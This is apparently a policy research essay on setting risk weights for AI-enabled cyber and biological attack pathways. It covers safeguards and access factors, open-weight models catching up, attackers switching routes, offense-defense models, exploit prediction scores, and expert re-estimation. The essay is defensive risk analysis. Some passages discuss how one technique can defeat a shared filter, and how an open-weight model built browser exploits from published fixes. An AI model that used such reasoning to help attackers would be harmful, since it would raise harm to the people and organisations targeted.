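A single failure can open many pathways at once. If the same filter covers hacking and biology, a technique that defeats it may give an attacker access to both. Suppose safeguards on two pathways each have a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 1 percent of years. If the failures share a cause, both could fail in 10 percent of years, even though the expected number of failures is the same.

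A shared failure also raises expected harm within a single pathway, because an attacker who gets help with several steps benefits more than one who gets help with a single step. In the two-route example, AI adds $2.1 million a year if a tenth of attackers get past one safeguard covering every step. If each step had its own safeguard, and attackers had an independent 10 percent chance of getting past each one, AI would add only $1.5 million. Murray and colleagues recommend looking for common causes that affect many risk models, such as tests that fail to bring out an AI model's full ability. A shared filter can be another such cause.

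Developers can also change their policies. The AI Lab Watch post quotes 2025 safety policies from OpenAI and Anthropic that would let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's policy stated that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. If a developer loosened a filter and the access factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the harm added by AI would rise fivefold, but scores on a benchmark run with safeguards off would stay the same.

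Finally, another company can release an open-weight model with the same capabilities. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same cyber capabilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

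Estimated gaps in general capability are shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates an average gap of about 4.4 months, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. The cyber measurements are the better guide for setting a cyber weight, because a model can be good at writing or ordinary programming and still be poor at attacking networks.

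An access factor for a new closed model is therefore accurate only for a limited time. Suppose the factor is 0.1 at release and rises to 1 when an open-weight model matches the closed model four to seven months later. The average access factor for that level of capability over the first year is then between 0.48 and 0.70. An analyst who used 0.1 for the whole year would underestimate the uplift by a factor of about five to seven. The closed model may have a more capable successor by then, and the safeguards on that successor still matter.

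The delay between closed and open-weight models may change. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. By September, Fasano and colleagues were reporting that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong capabilities for building complete exploits on its own. But if Barry's gap is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model's overall cyber score matches that of the best closed models in early 2026, before Mythos Preview. An open-weight model can catch up on one important step while still trailing on others, so an analyst should reset the access factor for each capability separately.

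Developers' filters already cannot block some pathways. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 attacked six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of computing power. The model worked out the flaws from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Delivering updates faster would lower the weight on this capability, but better filters on closed models would not.

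Open-weight models can also be cheaper, which allows more attempts. A full-length run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although that model did not get as far.

### Lower capability or blocked access

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to make an open-weight model less dangerous without relying on filters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material and 33.3 percent for the older Kimi K3. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) notes that the announcement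 came as fears grew about increasingly autonomous AI hacking.

The fall from 90.5 to 81 percent is a loss of capability, so it should be recorded in the model's score. The access factor should stay at about 1, because anyone who downloads the model gets its full capability. Entering 90.5 percent with an access factor of 0.895 would also give 81 percent, but it would mean that about one attacker in ten is shut out completely, when every attacker actually has a slightly weaker tool.

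The two versions of the calculation give different answers when an attack has several steps. Suppose an attack requires three tasks like those in the test, each with an independent chance of success. With the weaker model, all three succeed 53 percent of the time (0.81³). With the stronger model and an access factor of 0.895, they all succeed 66 percent of the time (0.895 × 0.905³). An analyst who entered 81 percent and also applied a discount for the missing training material would count the same measure twice.

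The cut also does not reduce what attackers can get elsewhere. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash already solved 85.7 percent of the tasks, so the cut only kept the best open-weight score from rising to 90.5 percent, which was roughly its stated purpose.

The loss may not be permanent either. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in the later stages of training (Maier, 2026). Someone with enough data and computing power might train some of the missing skill back in. The analyst would then have to raise the capability score only for attackers able to do this.

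### Should safeguards be part of the weights?

There is a good case for including safeguards in the risk weights, because harm depends on who can use a capability. If the weights ignored safeguards, a skill that only a few vetted defenders can use would count as much as one available to any amateur, and developers would get no credit for protecting a dangerous model.

The main objection is that developers would have a reason to exaggerate their safeguards. A company that claimed to have blocked a capability could get a lower danger score without making the model any less capable, and outsiders often can't check the claim. The discount could also be applied twice, because a regulator or safety team usually assesses the safeguards after seeing the danger score. In the two-route example, one discount of 0.1 correctly reduces the harm added by AI from $20.6 million to $2.1 million. A second would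 reduce it to about $200,000.

Another problem is that evaluators apply the same risk weights to every model, even though safeguards are specific to each model. If one company's filter lowered the weight on A2 from 0.45 to 0.045, an open-weight model with the same skill and no working filter would also get the lower weight and look ten times safer at that step.

It therefore seems better to record each model's access factor alongside its capability scores than to include it in the shared weights. The evaluator can then multiply each score by the access factor when estimating the harm from that model. It also helps to consider how much harm the model adds beyond what open-weight models already allow. If those models let attackers cause $20 million of harm a year and unrestricted use of a closed model would raise this to $28 million, an access factor of 0.1 means the closed model adds only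 $0.8 million. The AI Lab Watch post similarly argues that a developer only has to prevent help beyond what people can already get from open-weight, poorly protected or stolen models.

Another remedy is to publish two sets of weights, one with safeguards and one without. Anyone assessing safeguards separately can then start from the set without them, which makes double counting easier to avoid. The difference between the sets also shows how much of the claimed safety depends on filters and account checks. In the two-route example, they provide 90 percent of the reduction in uplift that takes the problem from $20.6 million to zero.

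But publishing two sets of weights also lets people choose the one they prefer, and a developer will tend to quote the lower numbers. Publishing only relative weights would not help, because a safeguard that reduces the risk from every capability by the same proportion leaves them unchanged. Each set should be published with its estimate of total harm. The set with safeguards should also include the name of the model it describes, the access factor for each capability, and who tested that factor and when. If an open-weight model later matches one of those capabilities, that capability's access factor in the estimate of total harm should be set to 1, even if the original developer's filter still works well.

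## Allowing for attackers who change their route

When patches, screening or filters defend one pathway, attackers often switch to another, which economists call substitution. A risk model that leaves this out overstates how much the defense reduces risk and still includes weight for skills that attackers no longer use.

### When attackers must choose one route

In the original two-route example, attackers tried both routes in every attempt. Suppose instead that they have time for only one and know which works better. Route A, through the flaw in the company's software, succeeds 20 percent of the time. Route B, through an employee who gives up a password, succeeds 10 percent of the time. They all take route A, so 20 of every 100 attempts succeed.

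The defense then cuts the chance of success at the first step of route A from 0.5 to 0.05. If attackers keep using route A, only 2 attempts in 100 succeed, and the defense seems to have removed 90 percent of the harm. But attackers who move to route B succeed 10 times in 100, so the defense has only halved the harm they do.

The table gives each step's marginal weight, with its relative weight in brackets. As before, A2 is taking control of the server and B2 is giving the employee's account administrator rights.

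| Step | Before the defense | After, nobody moves | After, half move | After, everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (defended) | 0.40 (44%) | 0.40 (89%) | 0.20 (35%) | 0 |
| A2 | 0.50 (56%) | 0.05 (11%) | 0.025 (4%) | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 (17%) | 0.20 (29%) |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 (43%) | 0.50 (71%) |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 20 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Before the defense was introduced, an AI model that was very good at tricking employees added no risk, because no attackers used route B. Once all attackers have switched to route B, the two skills it requires get all the risk weight. An analyst who assumed that attackers don't change routes would put 89 percent of the weight on exploiting the flaw, which attackers have stopped doing.

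When the routes are nearly equal, a tiny change in the defense can cause this jump. The two routes are equally good when route A's first step succeeds 25 percent of the time. If a defense leaves that rate at 26 percent, everyone stays on route A and 10.4 of every 100 attempts succeed, while at 24 percent everyone switches to route B and 10 succeed. Harm hardly changes, but both weights on route A drop to zero.

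A capability with a weight of zero can still become harmful. After the full defense, AI that raised A1 from 5 to 20 percent would change nothing, because route B would still be better, but AI that raised it to 50 percent would undo the defense completely. It makes sense to record the 25 percent threshold next to the zero, so that nobody assumes the capability is safe to ignore.

Substitution can also leave victims worse off. Suppose a successful attack costs the victim $100,000 on route A and $300,000 on route B, while the criminals collect the same ransom either way. They prefer route A at first because it works more often, succeeding in 20 of every 100 attempts. If a defense pushes them to route B, where only 10 in 100 succeed, the damage from 100 attempts rises from $2 million to $3 million. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a related result for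 cyberattacks on financial firms. If attackers always put in the same effort, better detection shifts that effort toward irreversible harms. That assumption matters a great deal, because an attacker who gives up when the odds worsen does no damage elsewhere.

### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

The best-known evidence of substitution comes from terrorism. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 study by William Landes found far fewer hijackings afterward. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders explains why he and Todd Sandler looked beyond hijackings. They expected terrorist groups to economize as firms do, shifting to a similar kind of attack when one kind requires more resources.

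Enders and Sandler (1993) tested this in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* with quarterly data on transnational attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used a vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind. They combined it with intervention analysis to test whether those numbers shifted when each of six policies began.

The metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and attacks in which terrorists barricaded themselves in with hostages increased. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* describes some kinds of attack as substitutes and others as complements, which rise and fall together. A US National Science Foundation article reports Sandler's conclusion that a shift from attacking facilities to attacking people may have meant fewer incidents but more human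 harm.

To set a weight, an analyst would need to know how many extra kidnappings or assassinations followed for each hijacking prevented, as well as the direction of these effects. Even a precise figure would describe the terrorist groups of that period, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for ransomware gangs. An analyst comparing attacks over time can also mistakenly attribute to the detectors the effects of other changes that happened around 1973.

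Later reviews give stronger support for the fall in hijackings than for a switch to other kinds of attack. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates the evidence for crime policies, rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings. Public Safety Canada, summarizing a systematic review, agrees that metal detectors reduce hijackings but says only that they may displace attacks to other types of terrorism. It also found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism measure.

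Criminologists add that displacement is far from inevitable. Sometimes crime also falls in places or forms that the defense never targeted, which they call a diffusion of benefits. Research on the metal detectors has found both displacement and diffusion, and the fall in diplomatic incidents looks like an example of diffusion. So in the two-route case, the 10 successes are a sensible upper estimate if the attackers' only other option is route B, and the real number could be much lower.

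### Can an attacker's choice be a fixed probability?

Terrorism analysts use a formula much like SaferAI's, threat × vulnerability × consequence, and have argued about it for years. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) warns that such formulas can misdirect spending on defense.

The factors depend on each other, so multiplying their averages can understate the risk. Suppose attackers strike on half of all days, and an attack would succeed 10 percent of the time on half of all days and 50 percent of the time on the rest. Multiplying the average success rate of 30 percent by the 50 percent chance of an attack gives 15 successes in 100 days. If the attackers strike only on the days with the higher success rate, they get 25.

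The US Department of Homeland Security used fixed probabilities in its 2006 bioterrorism assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents. Experts estimated how likely terrorists were to choose each target and pathogen, much as an engineer estimates how often a valve fails. In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council advised against using the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected its deficiencies. The committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It also objected that the department published only relative risks without the totals behind them, a weakness that relative weights share.

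Parnell, Borio and other members of the committee (2008) argue in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that experts using this method before the attacks of September 11, 2001 would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and to the use of planes as the weapon. Multiplying those probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is only partly convincing, because a complete risk model also adds up all the other possible attacks. The main problem arises when attackers pick the worst option. If 99 possible attacks would each kill 10 people and one would kill 3,000, treating them as equally likely gives an average of about 40 deaths, but an attacker who can identify the worst one would kill 3,000.

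Brown and Cox (2011) show in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that even well-informed experts can choose the wrong defense, because the attacker may learn something they don't know. In their example, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. An attacker who knows no more than the defender will choose B, so protecting against B looks best. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, they will choose B 60 percent of the time and otherwise try A. Splitting the protection then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for protecting only against B.

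Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows and choosing the defense whose worst result is least bad. In this example, the list also covers an attacker who can research both attacks and prefers A when both would work. Against that attacker, protecting only B leads to 342,000 expected deaths, compared with 144,000 for splitting. If the attacker learns nothing, splitting leads to 120,000 expected deaths and protecting only B leads to 60,000. A cautious defender would split, accepting 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker learns nothing in order to avoid 198,000 more if the attacker researches both attacks.

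Their other example shows how success rates taken from incident data can mislead. In an invented record of 2,111 attacks, both elite and ordinary attackers succeeded more often with type B than with type A. Elite attackers succeeded 91 percent of the time with B and 50 percent with A, and ordinary attackers 10 percent with B and 5 percent with A. But elite attackers had carried out nearly all the A attacks and ordinary ones nearly all the B attacks, so the overall success rate was 46 percent for A and 11 percent for B. Judged by those overall rates alone, moving attackers from A to B looks like a clear gain for defenders.

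If everyone switched to B and kept those rates, about 1,029 attacks would succeed, compared with the 230 that the pooled rate predicts. In a real dataset, the 91 percent would be unreliable because it comes from only 11 attacks. Still, a similar underestimate could occur in the two-route example if the attackers who leave route A are more skilled than those who normally use route B.

The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) defended the department's method. It replied that intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' goals and decisions before giving their probabilities, so the probabilities already reflected an intelligent adversary. It also argued that the committee's alternatives amounted to planning for the worst case, because they assumed that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage, when even the US government cannot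 always predict this. A realistic version would need data on terrorists' beliefs that do not exist. The department added that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of its priorities, though two methods from one department can agree and both be wrong about terrorists.

Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot account for what only the attackers know. That is true, but any risk model that predicts the attackers' best choice has the same difficulty. Despite the dispute, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk, found that the field still defines risk by threat, vulnerability and consequence.

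For capability weights, much depends on how often attackers get to practice. Ransomware groups make many attempts and soon see what works, so the committee's criticism fully applies to them. The department's objection is much stronger for someone planning a first biological attack, who has little to learn from and may choose a poor route out of ignorance or habit.

### Models of the offense-defense balance

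Attackers and defenders can also both get stronger, since both can use AI. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe present a simple model of attacks through software flaws, which suggests that growing investment by both sides favors attackers at first and defenders later.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker and a software maker search independently for the same flaw, each has probability q of finding it, and the maker fixes any flaw it finds. The attacker gets a usable flaw only if the maker misses it, which happens with probability q × (1 − q). That is about 5 percent when q is 5 percent, 25 percent when q is 50 percent, and about 5 percent again when q is 95 percent. AI that helps both sides equally therefore raises the risk until q reaches 50 percent, and lowers it after that.

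With the maker's search held fixed, the weight on the attacker's skill at finding flaws is 1 − q. It falls from 0.95 to 0.05 over the same range, but only if makers fix the flaws they find. If they fix half or fewer, the attacker's chances never start to fall, however good both sides become at finding flaws. Makers have so far fixed only a small share of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger, so the weight for that software should stay high for now.

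Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers what happens when AI makes attacks both numerous and varied. If an attacker has to get past n independent defenses, and each fails with probability p, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With ten defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1 percent chance of producing a breach. With twenty such defenses, the same chance requires about 21,000 attempts. Adding ten defenses can therefore offset a roughly 4,000-fold increase in the number of attacks.

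Attackers who learn are harder to stop. In Lohn's version of this case, a defense stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, so the defender has to notice the attacker before the last layer falls. If each attempt has a probability d of detection, the attacker gets through unnoticed with a probability of about:

(1 − d)ⁿ⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾ᐟᵖ

In Lohn's example, an attacker faces 15 defenses. Each takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected. A single attacker's chance of success is less than one in two million, but with 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is about 4.4 percent.

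If AI brings in 20 percent more attackers, the chance of a breach rises to 5.2 percent. If AI instead makes attackers 20 percent harder to detect, so that the detection rate falls from 5 to 4 percent, the chance of a breach rises to 59 percent. In a well-defended network, stealth therefore deserves far more weight than the ability to launch more attacks. The ability to break each defense in fewer attempts also deserves far more weight.

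Relative speed matters for a similar reason. In another version of the model, each layer only delays the attacker, and the probability of getting through all n layers undetected is e^(−λτn), where λ is the detection rate and τ is the time needed to beat one layer. With ten layers and λτ equal to 1, an attack succeeds 0.0045 percent of the time. If AI doubles the attackers' speed but not the defenders', that rises to 0.67 percent, about 150 times as high. If both sides become twice as fast, the chance of success per attack stays the same, but attackers have time for twice as many attacks. An analyst therefore cannot set a weight for speed by testing attackers alone.

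These results depend heavily on the layers being independent. One stolen administrator password may open several at once, in which case 15 defenses might protect only as well as five. Lohn also leaves out two opposing effects. Attackers may share what they learn, and a repair made after one attack may stop other attackers too. If nobody detects anything, the learning attacker always gets through, however many layers there are. That is consistent with AISI's test, where no security team was watching.

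In Lohn's equations, attackers also keep attacking the same network. Real attackers can leave a company with 15 good defenses and attack one with three instead. The protected company is safer, but the weights for the whole economy should reflect the targets attackers turn to next.

### Which side AI favors

Experts disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall in cybersecurity. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, but says defenders could gain the advantage later with a coordinated effort. It found that AI had influenced defense less than offense. At the time, most AI-driven attacks on software had happened only in research, while attacks on people, such as phishing, were already widespread. The recent rise in AI-assisted attacks has made the finding about software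 attacks out of date.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) doubts that there is a single answer. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike, while defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens on them. He concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages, weaken others and leave some unchanged. If he is right, an analyst should not multiply every cyber weight by a single factor for the offense-defense balance. Guo and colleagues' forecast of an overall short-term advantage for attackers is compatible with this, because defenders can still be gaining at some steps.

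In biology, much of the disagreement is about whether the defenses will hold. The forecasters surveyed earlier expected screening and model safeguards to help a lot, but even screening's supporters at Sentinel Bio have doubts about how robust it will be. The low end of Righetti's range for the risk with AI coaching is his central estimate without coaching, so his analysis allows for anything from almost no change to a disaster.

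The cyber models also transfer poorly to biology. A software maker can send a fix to every user within hours, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people one at a time. But a biological attacker gets far fewer attempts and learns less from each failure. It would be a mistake to assume that whichever side is winning in one field is also winning in the other.

### Three ways to include the response

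The simplest way to allow for substitution is to ask experts what share of attackers will use each route after a defense takes effect. If they expect 60 of 100 attackers in the two-route example to move, 30 to stay and 10 to give up, then 6.6 attempts succeed. To estimate these shares well, experts need incident counts for each type of attacker from before and after similar defenses took effect. Published figures on how often attackers use each entry route help, but they do not show whether the same criminals changed their methods or new ones arrived. The estimates can also go out of date quickly, because the next change in defenses may send attackers to another route.

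A best-response model instead calculates what attackers would do. According to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), modern theoretical work on counterterrorism typically has the government act before the terrorists choose their attacks. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox recommends a similar approach, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense and then picks a defense. Parnell, who chaired the National Research Council committee, says in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* that fixed probabilities can rank risks differently and may underestimate them.

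This method requires knowing each route's cost, chance of success and reward as the attacker sees them. It fails when attackers are badly informed, act out of habit or care about something the analyst left out. It also produces the sudden jumps described earlier. One remedy is to assume that attackers divide between the routes in proportion to their success rates. After the defense, five sixths of them would then take route B, and 8.7 of 100 attempts would succeed. If the two success rates were nearly equal, attackers would split about evenly instead of all switching at once. But the analyst would also have to estimate how strongly attackers respond to a difference in success rates.

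The third option is to calculate the weights across a range of plausible responses. It needs less data, because the analyst only has to decide which responses are plausible. In the two-route example, the weight on exploiting the flaw lies between 0 and 0.40, and the weight on turning an account into an administrator account lies between 0 and 0.50. The second weight exceeds the first once more than 44 percent of the remaining attackers have moved to route B. Experts may not know whether 60 or 80 percent will move, but if they agree that more than half will, the second capability should rank higher. Brown and Cox point out that more information has no value if it cannot change the decision.

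A range may be too wide to use for ranking, and people can quote whichever end suits them. An analyst who always plans for the worst end will treat every attacker as all-knowing, which was the department's complaint about the committee's proposals. Like the other two methods, a range covers only the routes on the analyst's list. The National Academies suggest red teams, which play the adversary with limited information and resources and can find attacks that nobody had listed.

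A range seems best for most weights, with one end assuming that attackers keep their current behavior and the other that they respond as effectively as they can. For ransomware, the published weights should sit closer to the best-response end, because those attackers learn quickly. For biological attacks, there is seldom enough evidence to prefer either end, so publishing both is more honest. Either way, each version of the weights should state what share of attackers the analyst expects to change route and by when, so that later incident data can prove the estimate wrong.

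## Deciding when to re-estimate the weights

The argument for updating weights continually assumes that the weights depend on defenses, defenses change while people are still using an evaluation's results, someone can measure the change, and better weights are worth the effort of estimating them. Each assumption holds for some pathways but not others.

The weights clearly depend on defenses in most cases. The main exception is a safeguard that covers every capability equally, which leaves the relative weights unchanged.

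The speed of change varies more. SaferAI's estimates cover the next 12 months. Within one year, the share of known-exploited flaws still unfixed after four weeks rose from 27 to 35 percent. Open-weight models have matched the cyber capabilities of closed models in four to seven months. Rules on DNA screening have taken years to go from announcement to enforcement. An annual review would come too late for a model safeguard, but it would probably be enough for screening.

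### Exploit prediction scores

Software security offers the best test of frequent updating, because defenders use two scoring systems side by side. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, based on properties of the flaw itself. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), EPSS scores change daily to account for new exploit code, attackers' activity and corrected information about flaws.

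EPSS can save defenders a lot of work. A team that fixes every flaw rated 7 or higher on CVSS has to fix about half of all published flaws, and catches about 75 percent of those that attackers exploit in the following month. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that a team using EPSS can catch roughly the same share by fixing 6 percent of flaws. Empirical Security produces the scores and sells support for them, so an outside test is useful.

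*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) considers a security team that can examine only 5 percent of new flaws and picks them 30 days after publication. It counts how many of the flaws that CISA added to its catalog over the next 180 days were on the team's list. For flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, a list based on EPSS included 16 of 40, and one based on CVSS included 5. For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, the EPSS list included 3 of 11, and the CVSS list included 4.

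The 2025 result is fairly solid. So many flaws share a CVSS score of 9.8 that the score alone could not determine which ones made the list, but even the luckiest choice among the tied flaws would have caught only 9 of those that CISA later listed. The 2026 numbers are too small to support a conclusion, since a different choice among the tied flaws would have given CVSS anywhere from 1 to 5. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were on neither list.

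This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of updating, because EPSS predicts exploitation and CVSS measures severity. EPSS might do better even if nobody refreshed it. One flaw from the study shows the effect of updating more directly. It was published in December 2025, and a week later EPSS gave it a 3.5 percent chance of exploitation. By day 30 the estimate had risen to 63.8 percent, and CISA added the flaw to its catalog in March. The early score was good enough for ranking, because it already put the flaw in the top 5 percent. But it was too low for calculating expected harm, since the day-30 score was about 18 times higher.

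CVSS ratings are also less stable than they look. Among flaws from 2025, a quarter of the CVSS list changed between day 7 and day 30, compared with 13.5 percent of the EPSS list. Several organizations supply the ratings, and they can disagree. The December flaw's rating fell from 9.9 to 8.8 when an assessment from the US National Vulnerability Database replaced another organization's.

### Aging or a better model?

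EPSS scores change daily, but the statistical model that calculates them stays the same until a new version replaces it. The model has been replaced four times since daily scores began in January 2021.

The most recent replacement, EPSS version 5, came out on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares it with version 4 on a measure of how well each ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.025. On the same data from May 4, 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633.

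The gap of 0.119 could exist because version 4 had aged as attackers changed their habits, or because version 5 is better built. To separate these effects, an analyst would retrain version 4's design on recent data and score it on the same day. If the retrained model scored 0.54, for example, aging would explain about a fifth of the gap, and better design and data would explain the rest. Empirical Security did not report such a test with the release.

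Indirect evidence suggests that version 5's gain came mainly from better design and data. Empirical Security reports that version 3 lost accuracy only slowly and slightly over two years, and version 4 was just 14 months old in May 2026. The company credits the gain to better modeling methods, a better classifier for published exploit code and several improved data feeds. It also lists more accurate probabilities, but those would raise a ranking score only if they changed the order of the flaws. The surge in new flaws during 2026 may have made version 4 lose accuracy faster than version 3 did, so how much of the gain came from better design and data remains a guess.

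Version 3's slow decline suggests that a fixed formula can last for two years if its inputs stay current, which is encouraging for anyone who maintains risk weights. It is not evidence that a fixed number would last as long, because Version 3 received new data every day. A risk weight that nobody updates is more like a score that was never recalculated after publication.

### Why frequent feedback is possible for software

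Empirical Security sees evidence of attackers exploiting about 12,000 flaws a month. A 5 percent change would be 600 flaws, more than five times the variation expected from chance if the cases were independent. Errors in the predictions therefore become visible within weeks.

Nobody gets feedback like this on pandemics. Righetti's central estimates of the annual probability of a deliberately caused epidemic are 0.15 percent without AI coaching and 1.0 percent with it. Although these differ almost sevenfold, ten years without an epidemic would be only 9 percent more likely under the lower estimate than under the higher one. A single year without an epidemic is therefore almost no evidence for lowering the biology weights.

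Researchers can still get feedback on individual steps in biology by placing test orders with DNA providers or measuring whether novices complete laboratory tasks. They can use these results to update the probability of a step, but the probability of the whole catastrophe has to come from a risk model.

Frequent feedback can also mislead, because it covers only what sensors can detect. CERT/CC (2022), a center that coordinates the handling of software flaws, pointed out in a critique of EPSS version 2 that network monitors had signatures for recognizing attacks on only about 10 percent of listed flaws. Some flaws in internet-connected devices had low scores even though attackers were known to use them. Version 4 added data from malware and from monitoring software on individual computers, which should have narrowed the gap. But an evaluator who ties weights to incident data will still tend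 to give more weight to attacks on monitored companies.

EPSS also does not estimate the impact of an exploited flaw or account for a particular organization's controls, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes. It can help estimate the probability of one step in a pathway, but it cannot replace a risk weight.

The same limits apply to expert-based risk models that rely on past incidents. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favors attacks that have been common, which they consider reasonable over 12 months. They also expect their method to underestimate total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and they recommend modeling those events separately. Updating more often would fix neither problem. For rare catastrophes, a sensible rule is that new evidence about a step can lower a weight, but a period without incidents can't do so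 on its own.

### Separating drift from learning

When a weight changes because experts corrected an earlier mistake, the change reflects learning rather than drift. The Forecasting Research Institute recorded a clear case of this when it surveyed forecasters before and after a laboratory trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology.

Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks, they attempted three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed all three, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The median forecaster had expected 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it.

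Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them.

The fall mostly reflected learning, since the trial did not change any defense or make any AI model less useful. Forecasters learned from the trial that AI had helped novices less than they had thought. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, and three months of other news had passed, so the trial may not account for the whole fall.

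Whether an evaluator should correct earlier published versions of a weight depends on why the weight changed. If the weight on laboratory help was too high because experts overestimated what AI could do for a novice, the evaluator should also correct every earlier version that relied on the same belief. If the weight fell because more DNA providers began to screen, the earlier versions were right for their dates and should stand.

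At each review, an analyst can ask experts to estimate both the weight's current value and its value at the last review. If experts said 30 percent last year, and now say 20 percent for today and 25 percent for last year, then 5 points of the fall come from learning (they corrected their earlier estimate) and 5 from drift (the value itself changed). Improvements in AI itself belong in the capability score and should not change the weight.

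A change of experts can look like a change in the risk or in what people know about it. Virologists in the survey expected 40 percent of the AI group to succeed, while forecasters with strong track records expected 16 percent. The groups were small, but an analyst who used virologists one year and forecasters the next could report a large fall even if nothing had changed and nobody had learned anything. Keeping some of the same people on the panel makes this easier to spot.

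Experts can also agree on an update before the evidence arrives. The institute asked forecasters what they would predict if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median outbreak forecast in that case rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If a later trial produced that result, an analyst could use the new forecast immediately and ask for new estimates only if something unexpected had also happened.

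### What new estimates cost

Re-estimation mainly requires expert time. Murray and colleagues report that one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant field. Nine experts worked on the ransomware scenario. Redoing all nine cyber scenarios every quarter, with nine experts on each, could occupy 27 people part-time all year.

Most updates need far less than a full re-estimate. Suppose a risk model has 20 parameters and experts estimate each one at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 100 questions. If a new defense affects one parameter, the experts only need to answer five questions again. If the change is in something measurable, such as the share of companies that have installed a patch, they may not need to answer any.

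Analysts can update a weight for a changed defense without asking experts again only if the original questions separated the attack from the defense. An expert who estimates an attacker's chance of getting into "a typical company" has to guess how many companies are unpatched, and the estimate goes out of date when that share changes. An estimate of the chance that an exploit works on an unpatched computer lasts longer, because the analyst can multiply it by the latest share of computers that are unpatched.

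Language models can simulate experts at much lower cost. In SaferAI's tests, the simulated estimates changed coherently when the researchers varied the attacker's skill or the strength of the defense, and they agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. But they fell far below human estimates for the number of attackers and the damage, so they are better suited to showing that a weight may need re-estimating than to setting it. An analyst should use the same language model each time, since a new one might give different answers to the same questions.

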